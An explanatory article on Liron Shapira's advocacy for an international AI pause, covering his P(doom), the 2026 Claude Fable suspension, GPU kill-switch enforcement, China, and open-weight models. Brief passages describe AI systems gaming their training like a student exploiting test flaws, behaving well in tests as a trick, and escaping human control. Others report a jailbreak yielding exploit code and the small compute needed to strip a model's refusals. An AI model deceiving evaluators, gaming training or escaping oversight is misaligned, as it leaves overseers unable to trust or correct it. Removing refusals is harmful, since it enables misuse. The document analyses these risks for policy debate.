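# Liron Shapira's advocacy for pausing AI and an international treaty

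## Who is Liron Shapira, and what does he want stopped?

Liron Shapira is a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur and the host of Doom Debates, an online show about whether advanced artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. He wants governments to agree by treaty to pause the development of AI models more capable than the best existing ones. In his version, people could keep using existing models, and the pause would last until someone can explain how a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every kind of thinking, would behave.

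The journalist Robert Wright introduced Shapira on his podcast as an AI pause activist and the founder or co-founder of a couple of companies. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a podcast conversation from the summer of 2026, Shapira said he was 38 and had worried about AI since college. At 20 he found Overcoming Bias, the blog from which the forum LessWrong grew, and through it Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for some two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Shapira says he agrees with Yudkowsky on nearly everything important. According to the fundraising page for his show, Doom Debates, it began in 2024 and he takes no income from it. He told Holly Elmore, the director of the American campaign organization PauseAI US, that he is a member. He likes technology a good deal, and told Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join Harvard's public policy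 school, that the past and present of AI are "going great" and that his whole argument concerns the future.

### P(doom) and the reasoning behind it

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Shapira puts his at 50% by 2050. He counts as doom any outcome in which humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have held, so the figure includes some futures in which people survive. He estimates about a 10% chance that an AI improves itself beyond control within the next year or two, and about a 40% chance that an unstoppable AI brings doom by the early 2030s. He is in a hurry because he sees most of the risk falling within a few years.

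Shapira often widens his 50% estimate to a range of 10 to 90%, and he regards any double-digit estimate as reasonable. He told his interviewer, Peter Clarke, that he says 50% partly to show how far he stands from people who say 0.01%, whom he considers badly overconfident. The estimate still matters to his policy. When Casper gave a P(doom) of 5 to 10%, Shapira agreed that such a risk should shape policy, but said that at those odds he would start to favor acceleration, because a good AI might prevent a nuclear war. He puts the chance of a nuclear war that returns humanity to the Stone Age at 1% a year, which compounds to about 21% by 2050. The danger from AI clearly outweighs that at 50%, but not at the bottom of his range.

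Shapira defended this reasoning on June 6, 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, where attendees took turns challenging him. He argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that developers will not align the first superintelligences (make them reliably do what their makers want), and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium.

He used "soon" to mean roughly ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. One challenger argued that such a system might need more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira answered that the human brain runs on 20 watts, so much greater efficiency is physically possible, and he readily accepted the challenger's date of 2032. A definition this broad is easy to defend but gives little guidance on when to stop.

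On alignment, Shapira argued that developers use black-box methods, rewarding outputs that look right while seeing little of what goes on inside. He compared the result to a student who gets top marks by spotting flaws in the test. A challenger named Ishan replied that a neural network starts blank, with no wish to harm anyone, so there is no reason to think training merely covers such a wish. Shapira set today's models aside and answered with an analogy. He said an observer five billion years ago would have had no precedent for life, yet some planets were heading towards it, and the world is now heading towards self-copying superintelligent programs in a similar way. The analogy shows that a lack of precedent is weak evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think this outcome is likely, which is what Ishan had asked for when the flags went up.

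Shapira's claim about a lethal equilibrium held up worst under challenge. He imagined many parties, each with an obedient superintelligence, in an arms race far less stable than the nuclear one. He conceded that a single aligned system with a big enough lead could keep the peace, and that several sufficiently intelligent ones might negotiate a settlement. When challengers asked why he assumed many parties, he said he had not thought about whether the leading company would pull away and "could go either way". A couple of weeks later he told Clarke that the peaceful scenario had somewhat convinced him and that most of his P(doom) now comes from a failure of alignment, which is the main basis of his case for a pause.

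### The scope of the pause

*Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* (June 16, 2026) contains Shapira's most precise account of what he wants stopped. Speaking with Nathan Labenz and Prakash Narayanan, the hosts of the livestream AI in the AM, he proposed "no more frontier capabilities upgrades for a while", starting that day. He would keep every existing model, including the newest. At a minimum, he wants the world to "get ready to pause", which he describes as the position of Yudkowsky's research organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By his description, MIRI holds that governments should at least prepare to stop because nobody knows when to do it. Shapira calls the machinery for stopping a pause button.

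The minimum, preparation, is much easier to accept than the full proposal because it doesn't require giving up any new models or having a P(doom) of 50%. Casper, whose P(doom) is 5 to 10%, told Shapira he would be very happy to see a treaty. Labenz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both expressed openness to a coordinated slowdown, and Shapira welcomed their statements as support for preparation.

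Shapira explains the urgency with what he calls the Icarus graph, after the figure in Greek myth who flew too close to the sun. The graph shows life improving with each new model until AI escapes human control, when the line drops straight down. In a familiar parable, a turkey takes each day's feeding as proof of the farmer's goodwill. Shapira says his graph is crueler because each day is also better than the one before. On this view, good experiences with AI don't show when to stop.

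The same feature makes the graph hard to test, because years of benefit are consistent with both the graph and an optimist's forecast. Shapira admits that three years earlier he would also have called a pause prudent, and that humanity then "kind of gambled and won". If governments had taken that advice, nobody would have the models he now wants to keep. He answers that each win brings the world closer to a point of no return, the breakthrough after which AI takes over AI research. He cannot say where that point is, so he would rather stop too early.

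Labenz asked how narrow a pause could be and still capture most of the benefit, and whether a workable ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) would be enough. Shapira replied "vaguely I would say frontier AI capabilities", returned to the Icarus argument, and never said whether the narrower ban would be enough. That ban would cover the event he describes as the point of no return. But he also expects the danger to come from a new method beyond today's language models, and human researchers might find that method without AI's help. This would be a reason to prefer the broader ban, but he did not give it.

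His wording also leaves it unclear whether developers could keep building teams of AI agents from existing models. Earlier in the conversation he suggested that such teams, with some agents checking the others' work, might overcome the unreliability that limits current systems. A ban on training stronger models would allow them, but a ban on "capabilities upgrades" might not. Labenz later made a more exact proposal. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) reports that in September he suggested companies agree to cap "opaque serial depth", the number of computing steps a model may take before it has to put its reasoning into some external form. The cap would address only one danger, but it would set a numerical limit that inspectors could in principle check.

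Shapira does not claim to have drafted a law. At the end of the June conversation, he said that policy is "really not even my wheelhouse" and that his show had no really strong episodes on it. As of early December 2026, that conversation appears to be his fullest statement of what he wants stopped, and he does not appear to have revised it since.

### When development could resume, and whether safety research continues

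Shapira would keep the pause in place until there is some way to understand what a superintelligence would want and what equilibrium it would settle into. He described MIRI's earlier work on such equilibria as a rich and neglected field, and said that progress there might allow development to restart. He wants this theoretical understanding because he thinks good behavior in tests can be a trick, so more tests cannot show that an AI is aligned. But he did not say who would judge whether a theory is good enough, what test it would have to pass or when there would be a review, so the pause could last indefinitely.

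The condition also requires somebody to do the research, which Casper challenged in a Doom Debates episode the same month. He supports a pause but would also halt research on making superhuman systems follow their creators' goals. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in total. Similarly, he argued, if alignment research makes powerful AI less risky to build, companies will build more of it, and total risk may rise. He added that such research lets companies look responsible while they avoid harder questions about their power. He exempted work that removes dangerous abilities from models, which is his own field.

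Shapira's objection was about messaging. He already has to persuade people that AI will be very powerful, that it needs a pause and that alignment teams are not doing enough, and he begged Casper not to add that those teams do harm. He did not contest the argument from the Jevons paradox. Minutes earlier, he had said that many followers of Yudkowsky, himself included, consider what now passes for alignment research "fake" and a distraction, because it studies the quirks of systems that a different kind of AI will replace. His position is coherent if he wants theoretical work to continue and expects little from the rest. He has not said how a treaty would distinguish the two, and experiments on the most capable models can serve both safety and capability.

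### The suspension of Claude Fable

Shapira set out his proposal four days after the US government forced a leading AI company to withdraw a model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

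On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter" to Anthropic, a notice that tells a particular company it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that evening that its other models were still available.

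The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic. The company says the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and produce code to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests, and it promised the government earlier access to future models.

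Lutnick ended the license requirement in a June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Public access to Fable returned on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

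While the suspension was still in force, Shapira welcomed it because technology companies could no longer believe themselves untouchable and nobody could now call government action on AI unimaginable. He also called it a "clown show", with bad motives, shifting explanations and no thought for China or a treaty, and said it was probably time for a new administration. Narayanan agreed that the industry had been deluded about its immunity, but worried that unstructured and seemingly vengeful regulation amounts to "a small tyranny" and leads technologists to mistrust the state. Shapira agreed with most of this but still considered the suspension a win.

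The precedent is real but narrower than he made it sound. A US agency took a commercial model away from its users within hours by sending one letter. But it did not order Anthropic to stop training new models, and it left rival companies alone. In one respect the action was the reverse of Shapira's plan, since he would keep Fable and stop work on its successors. New models soon followed. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September. Government involvement had grown by then, in the form of review before release. Narayanan described a voluntary White House clearance process that took about thirty days.

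Critics of a pause draw the opposite lesson from the same event. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir cites the suspension as a sign that states can no longer stop AI, because Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out and rival systems could already reproduce the flagged behavior. This is a good objection to suspending one company's model over an ability that many models share, but it has less force against the rule Shapira wants, which would apply to all frontier developers.

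### The economic objection

Narayanan's main argument against a pause was economic. He estimated that companies would spend $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure over the following two years and would need strong growth from 2027 to 2029 to earn it back. He said that the specialized chips have no use besides AI, and that a pause would therefore cut the share prices of the ten largest companies by 90% and guarantee a depression. He argued that policymakers would not accept that to avert what he called a vague and unspecified disaster.

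Shapira answered that there would be no literal depression, because the money "has already been spent" and society would still have its resources. He added that today's models could create trillions of dollars more in value through the uses people have already found for them. He argued that the economy has "a glide path" because investors have not priced superintelligence into current shares.

Part of Narayanan's case fails against Shapira's proposal, because the pause would leave existing models in use and chips that are good only for AI could still run them. The prediction of a depression also looks too strong. Spending of $500 billion to $750 billion a year is around 2% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, and much of it goes to imported equipment. Losing that spending suddenly could cause a recession, but it would have to set off a financial collapse to cause anything like the 1930s,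 when US output fell by more than a quarter. Narayanan asserted the 90% fall in share prices without arguing for it.

Shapira's reply has weaknesses too. Narayanan was talking about the next two years, so much of the money had not been spent, and canceled orders would hurt chipmakers and builders immediately. Value to users is also different from revenue for owners. Recovering the cost of $1.5 trillion of equipment over five years would take $300 billion a year in revenue, before electricity, wages or profit. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Shapira discussed on his show in May 2026, was $44 billion, about a seventh of that. Other companies also earn money from AI, and revenue could grow. Casper cited an estimate that only 16% of the world's people use generative AI, though many of the rest are poor. Frozen models might eventually pay for the build-out, but Shapira offered no figures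 showing that they would. Share prices can also depend on several more years of ordinary improvement, even if investors don't expect superintelligence, and a pause would prevent that improvement.

A pause that kept existing models running would probably cause serious losses for investors and a sharp fall in construction, but this would be far less severe than the catastrophe Narayanan described. His political point still holds, because governments also try hard to avoid recessions. By September he was arguing on the same livestream that the point of no return had been economic and that the world had passed it months before.

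Shapira also conceded that a pause would delay scientific and medical breakthroughs. He expects to want the latest frontier model himself the next time he is ill or injured.

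## How does he answer the objections about China and enforcement?

A common objection to a pause is that if the United States stops, China will carry on and take the lead. This doesn't apply to what Shapira and the best-known campaigners on his side propose, because none of them wants one country to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, quotes the campaign group PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, who all ask for a halt that includes China. But a mutual pause needs China's agreement, a way to catch cheats and a way to deal with countries that stay out.

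### The two-key pause button

At an online symposium in early 2026, Shapira explained how he would bring China into a treaty. Another participant had just named the rivalry between the US and China as his main reason to expect doom. Shapira published the discussion as *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*. Berlinski is a journalist who writes about international politics.

Shapira would enforce a pause through GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most frontier AI. Manufacturers would build every GPU to "phone home", periodically contacting a central system for permission to keep operating. The US and China would each hold a key to that system. If both governments decided that AI had become too dangerous, they would turn their keys, permission would lapse, and the GPUs would all stop at the same time, so neither country would give up a lead by stopping first.

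Shapira called a pause button the "least insane" policy he had seen. He would press it now, but he expects governments to wait for a frightening event.

A switch this blunt would also turn off the existing models he wants people to keep, because they run on the same chips. MIRI has published a more detailed plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Shapira told the symposium that his argument about AI came from that book, though he does not appear to have endorsed the treaty text. Under the draft, inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips so a data center could run finished models but not train large new ones. Inspectors would switch off any chips whose use they could not verify.

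Shapira would welcome a halt button that governments kept ready for later, but MIRI advises in a footnote to its draft against holding a halt in reserve while research continues. MIRI thinks the situation is already out of hand, but offers to help with such plans in case governments prefer them.

Shapira cited the avoidance of nuclear war as evidence that rivals can cooperate on something this hard. Many people in the 1940s reasonably expected such a war, and the world came close, but "somehow we muddled through". However, the US and the Soviet Union avoided using nuclear weapons while building tens of thousands of them, and a pause requires rivals not to build. Arms treaties are a closer parallel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, four such failures would be far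 too many. Shapira later said in the symposium that humanity "got lucky with nukes", which makes the precedent a poor basis for confidence.

He also argued that governments can still monitor AI, because data centers need huge amounts of power and depend on a supply chain that inspectors could watch. A rough calculation supports this for frontier training runs. The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second and draws about 700 watts. At 40% of that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 of them to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The chips alone would draw 20 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from anyone watching the power grid.

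MIRI's limit is much lower, at 10^24 operations. About 290 chips could reach it in the same time on 200 kilowatts, as much as a large commercial building might use. Energy use would probably expose a country building the next frontier model, but it might not expose smaller violations of a strict treaty. Shapira expects even this means of detection to work for only a few years, as capable AI spreads to laptops, and he doubts a pause would gain much time.

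### Refusal, rival chips and hidden sites

As Shapira describes it, nothing happens if only one government turns its key. This protects each country from sabotage by the other, but it also gives each a veto. If an experiment alarmed Washington while Beijing suspected a bluff, Washington could still shut its own data centers by law, but it would then be pausing alone, which the two keys were supposed to prevent.

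Under a different rule, either key alone could stop every chip. A frightened government could then act at once, but each country could also shut down the other's AI industry during a trade dispute or a war, so neither would be likely to accept the rule. Shapira has not discussed this choice. He also has not said how each side would know that the other's chips obey the signal, even though China makes its own AI chips.

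He has partly addressed what would happen if a third country made chips. He said all GPU manufacturing would have to include the switch, but not who would force manufacturers to install it. MIRI's draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, and treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. Refusing these sales could delay a newcomer for years, because very few companies make the most advanced equipment, but it would not stop a country that had built its own complete supply chain.

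If a state hid a data center, he says, its energy use and purchases would reveal it. MIRI's draft adds satellite and thermal imaging, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and inspections at 24 hours' notice. Within 120 days, governments would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit, so small undeclared clusters would pose little danger unless somebody secretly linked them. But inspectors would end up supervising many universities and small companies.

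A country could leave this treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine the US or China complying if either had decided to race.

### Whether China would agree

In late 2025, Shapira hosted a debate about Chinese motives, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued that the US and China are running two separate races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools it can control. The other, which Tegmark called a suicide race, is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He said the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. He also repeated Elon Musk's account of giving senior Chinese officials this warning in spring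 2023. According to Tegmark, China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

This gives China a selfish reason to stop, which a treaty needs. But it works only if China's leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that they could not control it. The two races use the same data centers and training runs, so a government that doubted either point would see a pause as giving up the race for dominance. Musk's story is weak evidence about their beliefs, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI dealt largely with the content chatbots produce.

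Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubted that governments would cooperate enough. His main fear was tyranny rather than losing to China, and he warned that a ban would leave superintelligence research to one approved group, perhaps a "global governmental cartel". In his recap, Shapira attributed the disagreement to their different P(doom) estimates and predicted that the two men would want similar policies if both put it at 25% or 40%. The difference in estimates probably explains much of their disagreement about whether to act, but a higher P(doom) would not make a cartel safer or China more willing to sign.

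In 2026 AI risk reached talks between the United States and China. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe visiting China as private researchers to discuss the loss of control over AI, about two weeks before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi that had AI on its agenda. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the governments to use a September meeting to start securing more time for work on AI control, and proposed that the two presidents issue a joint statement afterwards. These early steps are still far from a shared switch for the world's chips.

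In a January 2026 Doom Debates interview, Shapira asked Audrey Tang, Taiwan's ambassador for cyberspace governance, about a treaty and a pause. She replied that she had signed a declaration in favor of red lines, which are limits that societies agree AI must not cross. She wanted communities to practice on small, local limits before countries wrote large ones into treaties. Shapira then asked whether manufacturers should build an off button into GPUs that a few of the leading AI countries could vote to use. Tang doubted that governments would choose such a switch at all.

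Tang compared this to answering early signs of ozone damage with a stop button for all the world's refrigerators. She thought the policy "defensible" but not "probable", because no civilization that has refrigeration gives it up. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone, governments set deadlines that pushed industry to replace the harmful coolants. She wanted to do the same with AI by improving measurement, developing designs whose workings researchers can inspect, and then phasing out the opaque ones.

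Shapira answered that experts would have given the ozone layer decades, while many give AI five years or less. He guessed that Tang was behaving like someone with a P(doom) of 10% and said that anyone at 30% would want the button. Tang, who refuses to put a number on doom, rejected this and said that a shorter timeline does not change the order in which the work has to happen.

Her analogy is a little unfair to his question, since a refrigerator with an off button still keeps food cold. It is a stronger argument against pressing the button, which governments would find much easier if they had a substitute to offer. Shapira also never asked Tang the obvious question of whether Taiwan would agree to have TSMC install the button. His plan would depend on TSMC to do this, and earlier in the interview he had called it the world's leading chip manufacturer.

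### Who decides, and what keeps money and people from leaving

Ball returned to the subject in March 2026 with a list of questions for supporters of a pause, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *A bilateral AI pause?*. He assumed that the US and China had already reached a deal and asked what would have to be true before it ended, who would judge this, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed. He also asked whether the US would need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories and AI laboratories elsewhere, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports. He observed that such measures are common in autocracies and wondered whether they meant that the agreement had to include every country able to host large data centers.

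Shapira does not appear to have answered this list of questions from Ball. His explanation from the debate does not answer them either, because they arise however high P(doom) is. The two keys make Ball's question about ending a pause harder to answer. If both countries have to consent to a restart, either can block it indefinitely, but if one can restart alone, the pause ends as soon as either loses patience.

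MIRI's draft treaty addresses part of this by giving the decision to a new agency instead of leaving it to the US and China alone. The agency would have a 15-member council, with permanent seats for the US, China, Russia, Britain and France. A majority could change the limits on training, and no member would have a veto. That would avoid a deadlock between the US and China, but each would have to accept being outvoted on a matter it considers vital to its security. The treaty also has no end date and sets no test for when AI has become safe enough for development to resume. Any amendment to its main text needs the consent of every member.

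The draft confirms some of Ball's fears about controls on money and people. Members could not fund banned research anywhere, which amounts to a narrow form of capital control. The agency could interview people who had worked in restricted fields and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. The draft does not mention taking away passports, and the monitoring might cover few people. It cites an Amazon research chief who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with the computing budget for a frontier model. Still, a democracy would be tracking scientists who had broken no law. There is some precedent, since governments already restrict people who know nuclear secrets, but supporters of a pause ought to defend the tracking openly.

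### Airstrikes and countries outside the treaty

In spring 2026 Shapira had to defend the use of force at a particularly bad time. By his account in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, while Altman's family was inside, and a shooting at or near the house followed the next day. The person who threw the firebomb had apparently joined PauseAI's online chat briefly and posted a couple of dozen messages, but won no agreement there. Some people, including the investor Marc Andreessen, treated this as proof of a connection. Shapira condemned the attacks without qualification and invited anyone who thought people like him had called for violence to debate him. John Alioto, an AI engineer with 25 years' experience, accepted.

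They argued mostly about one paragraph that Yudkowsky published in Time on March 29, 2023. He called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and to set a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exception for militaries. He wanted immediate multinational agreements and the tracking of every GPU sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike".

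Shapira said that any law that governments mean to enforce has this structure. A guard at the Hoover Dam may shoot somebody who comes to bomb it, and supporting that rule is not a call for violence. He had always pictured the major AI powers signing, nobody daring to cheat and no strike ever happening. He argued that Yudkowsky had to name the last resort because governments might otherwise agree on a token penalty. A country facing sanctions of $1 billion a year might happily pay that and build superintelligence anyway.

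Alioto held neither Shapira nor Yudkowsky responsible for the attacks. He objected to violent rhetoric because he thought it alarms people, invites misunderstanding and discredits the speaker's other points. He urged Shapira to imitate the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued publicly against nuclear weapons, rather than the Weather Underground, which planted bombs. He was puzzled that Shapira could foresee the end of the world from today's AI but not the effect of talk about airstrikes. He would have accepted the phrase "sufficient enforcement", even if it covered military action. Shapira replied that this phrase would permit the same strike, only less explicitly. Shapira was right that the policy would be the same, but this doesn't answer Alioto's worry about how people react to the words.

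Alioto's other objection was more damaging. Shapira kept describing a strike on a country that had broken the treaty, and Alioto pointed out that Yudkowsky's text also covers countries that never signed. If France stayed out, he said, its allies might bomb a data center in Paris. The text supports this reading, since it expressly mentions a country outside the agreement. This weakens the comparison with ordinary law, because a national law binds even people who opposed it, while a treaty generally binds only the states that join.

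Shapira conceded part of this objection. He "somewhat" agreed that strikes on data centers in France or Russia, following a pact between the US and China alone, would be excessively violent and "internationally lawless". He accepted that Yudkowsky should have specified that many countries must sign.

The concession fits badly with the two-key plan. At Berlinski's symposium, Shapira gave the keys to the same two countries, the US and China, and their button would stop GPUs everywhere, including in countries that had never agreed. Turning off a French data center remotely is far less violent than bombing it, but it would still be done without France's consent, and the lack of consent was part of his reason for calling the strikes lawless. If a third country made chips without the switch, the two keyholders could apply trade pressure but, by his own standard, could not use force. The plan would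 be consistent if the US and China reached a deal first and brought in other countries before anyone enforced it. His question to Tang about a vote among a few leading countries goes slightly in that direction, but he has not set out such a sequence.

MIRI's draft is more aggressive than the position he took with Alioto. It would let any member sabotage or bomb AI facilities in a country outside the treaty if there were credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. Members would usually have to try measures such as sanctions first, and the council would review an attack only after it had begun. MIRI bases this on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but that reading is contested because the Charter refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The UN Security Council could settle the legal question by authorizing a strike, but France and Russia could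 each veto one on their own territory.

Force is also least useful against China, the country in the original objection. Neither the US nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war, so a pause between them would last only as long as both preferred it to racing.

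## Why does he oppose open-weight release of frontier models?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Even if the US and China both kept to a pause, neither could take back a model that the public had already downloaded. Shapira treats open-weight release as a danger once models become powerful enough. But he does not appear to have called for a law against it, and much of what he has said about it consists of questions to other people.

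### What he has said about open models

Shapira gave his most direct warning in late 2024, in a conversation with an OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon, which The Cognitive Revolution published as *roon's Heroic Duty*. He assumed for the sake of argument that OpenAI and Anthropic were aligning their closed models well, and asked whether a later version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, would be "like a missile that you can just point at any goal". One company's safeguards achieve little if another company gives away a similar model whose safeguards users can remove.

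roon thought this entirely possible but doubted that Meta would keep publishing its best models. He said Meta did so partly to attract researchers, and that above some level of ability an immediate release would be irresponsible. Shapira asked whether roon's P(doom), which was below 1%, depended on Meta stopping. roon said no, because somebody would still need a lot of computing power to turn an open model towards a goal such as building a bioweapon. Shapira changed the subject without answering this. When he later suggested that open models would drift towards ruthless pursuit of goals, roon replied that they too learn from human writing first, and Shapira accepted the point.

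In May 2025 Shapira debated Himanshu Tyagi, an engineering professor at the Indian Institute of Science and co-founder of Sentient, an open-source AI company that had raised $85 million. The description of *This $85M-Backed Founder Claims Open Source AGI is Safe* (2025) includes the question of whether open-sourcing the development of frontier AGI is a good idea or "a reckless way to raise humanity's P(doom)". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The wording suggests that Shapira considers it reckless, but the question concerns future systems, not the open models of 2025.

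He sounded much calmer on April 24, 2026, when a viewer asked about open models such as China's Kimi starting to outscore OpenAI and Anthropic. Shapira estimated in *Live Q&A* that open models would always trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months. Most of his answer was about business. He pays perhaps 20% more than he has to for cloud servers because they are convenient, and he thought AI customers might do the same. He called the closeness of open models "yet another pressure cooker element" in the race between companies, but he did not object to their release or propose a ban.

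He had also passed up a chance to take a position in 2024, when Robert Wright named Meta's releases as an obstacle to a pause. Shapira responded in *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* by discussing the value of open letters about AI risk.

Judging by this record, he probably tolerates today's open models but fears much more capable ones. A pause would indirectly prevent the release of those more capable models, because nobody would be allowed to build them. His position on closed models that already exist is less clear. His proposed stop to "frontier capabilities upgrades" would not prevent Anthropic from publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5, because doing so would not advance the frontier. Publication would be irreversible, however, and he has not said whether he would allow it.

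### Why released weights weaken a pause

The suspension of Fable in June 2026 depended on the model being closed. Anthropic could cut off every user within hours because they all reached the model through servers it could control. If it had published the weights, copies would have stayed on private machines around the world, and the government's letter would have had little effect on them.

Governments have a much better chance of stopping an open model before it exists. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, reports that Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 H100 chips, using 3.8×10^25 operations. That is 38 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and inspectors could probably find a data center with that many chips. Once Meta published the weights in July 2024, monitoring its data centers would no longer let governments control how people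 used the model.

Modifying a released model takes far less computing power than training it, which weakens roon's reply. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using about 2.4 trillion operations per token. Retraining it to stop refusing harmful requests would take about 2.4×10^19 operations, assuming a generous ten million tokens. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed could do that in roughly an hour with standard memory-saving methods. roon's point is stronger if the model lacks the knowledge to design a weapon, because removing refusals does not add that knowledge.

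MIRI's draft would leave clusters of 16 H100s undeclared. Such a cluster is too slow to train a frontier model, but its 1,280 gigabytes of memory are enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so its owner could run a very large open model in private. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check much smaller sites than the draft covers.

Shapira thinks even this much hardware will soon be unnecessary. At Claire Berlinski's symposium in early 2026, he said that the best model an off-the-shelf MacBook could run matched the best that money could buy a year and a half before. He mentioned the laptop again when discussing monitoring, saying that in a few years "we don't even have a throat to choke", meaning that governments would have no company or data center to act against.

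He cited no measurement, but the 18-month figure is plausible. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have. On common tests it scored about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out that January and was close to the best models of late 2024 in mathematics and coding. The delay in those subjects may therefore have been well under 18 months. It is probably longer for work that needs broad factual knowledge, because small models can store less of it.

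If the 18-month delay held, a good laptop could run a model as capable as Fable 5 by about the end of 2027. By Shapira's account, that would not be a catastrophe, since he wants people to keep Fable. The danger he fears would reach laptops only after somebody had built a far more capable model, so his argument is mainly a reason to pause before anyone builds one.

The argument also leaves out the difference between running a model and building a better one. Scott Alexander draws this distinction in a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to share its work because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier developer. He now says that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it, because progress takes enormous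 computing power.

Shapira expects that barrier to fall. He told Wright in 2024 that somebody would discover a way to build superintelligence that needs little hardware. If he is right, a treaty that relies on monitoring data centers would eventually fail even if nobody had ever published weights. Governments would then have to restrict the research itself.

### The case for open models

Tyagi's company, Sentient, worries less about extinction than about a few companies controlling AGI. CryptoSlate's *Utopia or dystopia?* reports that Sentient exists to compete with closed AGI, and quotes Tyagi's colleague Kolli as saying that OpenAI abandoned an open, non-profit mission once it saw how much money it could make. Tyagi also makes the technical argument that many different models, collaborating and competing, can do complex tasks that no single model can, according to TOKEN2049's *Building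 Open AGI Loyal to Humanity* (2025), a summary of his talk at a conference in Dubai.

This may be true of what AI can do, but the result could still be unsafe. Companies can also combine closed models, so the technical argument does not require open weights. Shapira's exchange with roon suggests how he would respond on safety. roon compared a world of many AIs to trading firms, which exploit one another's mistakes but operate under the rules of an exchange and a government. Shapira argued that if two businesses compete to maximize profit, each will remove whatever makes its AI less single-minded. roon thought this was probably right, but still expected something more complicated than doom. roon's comparison also depends on regulators who can find and punish the firms, which is much harder when anyone can run the AI anonymously.

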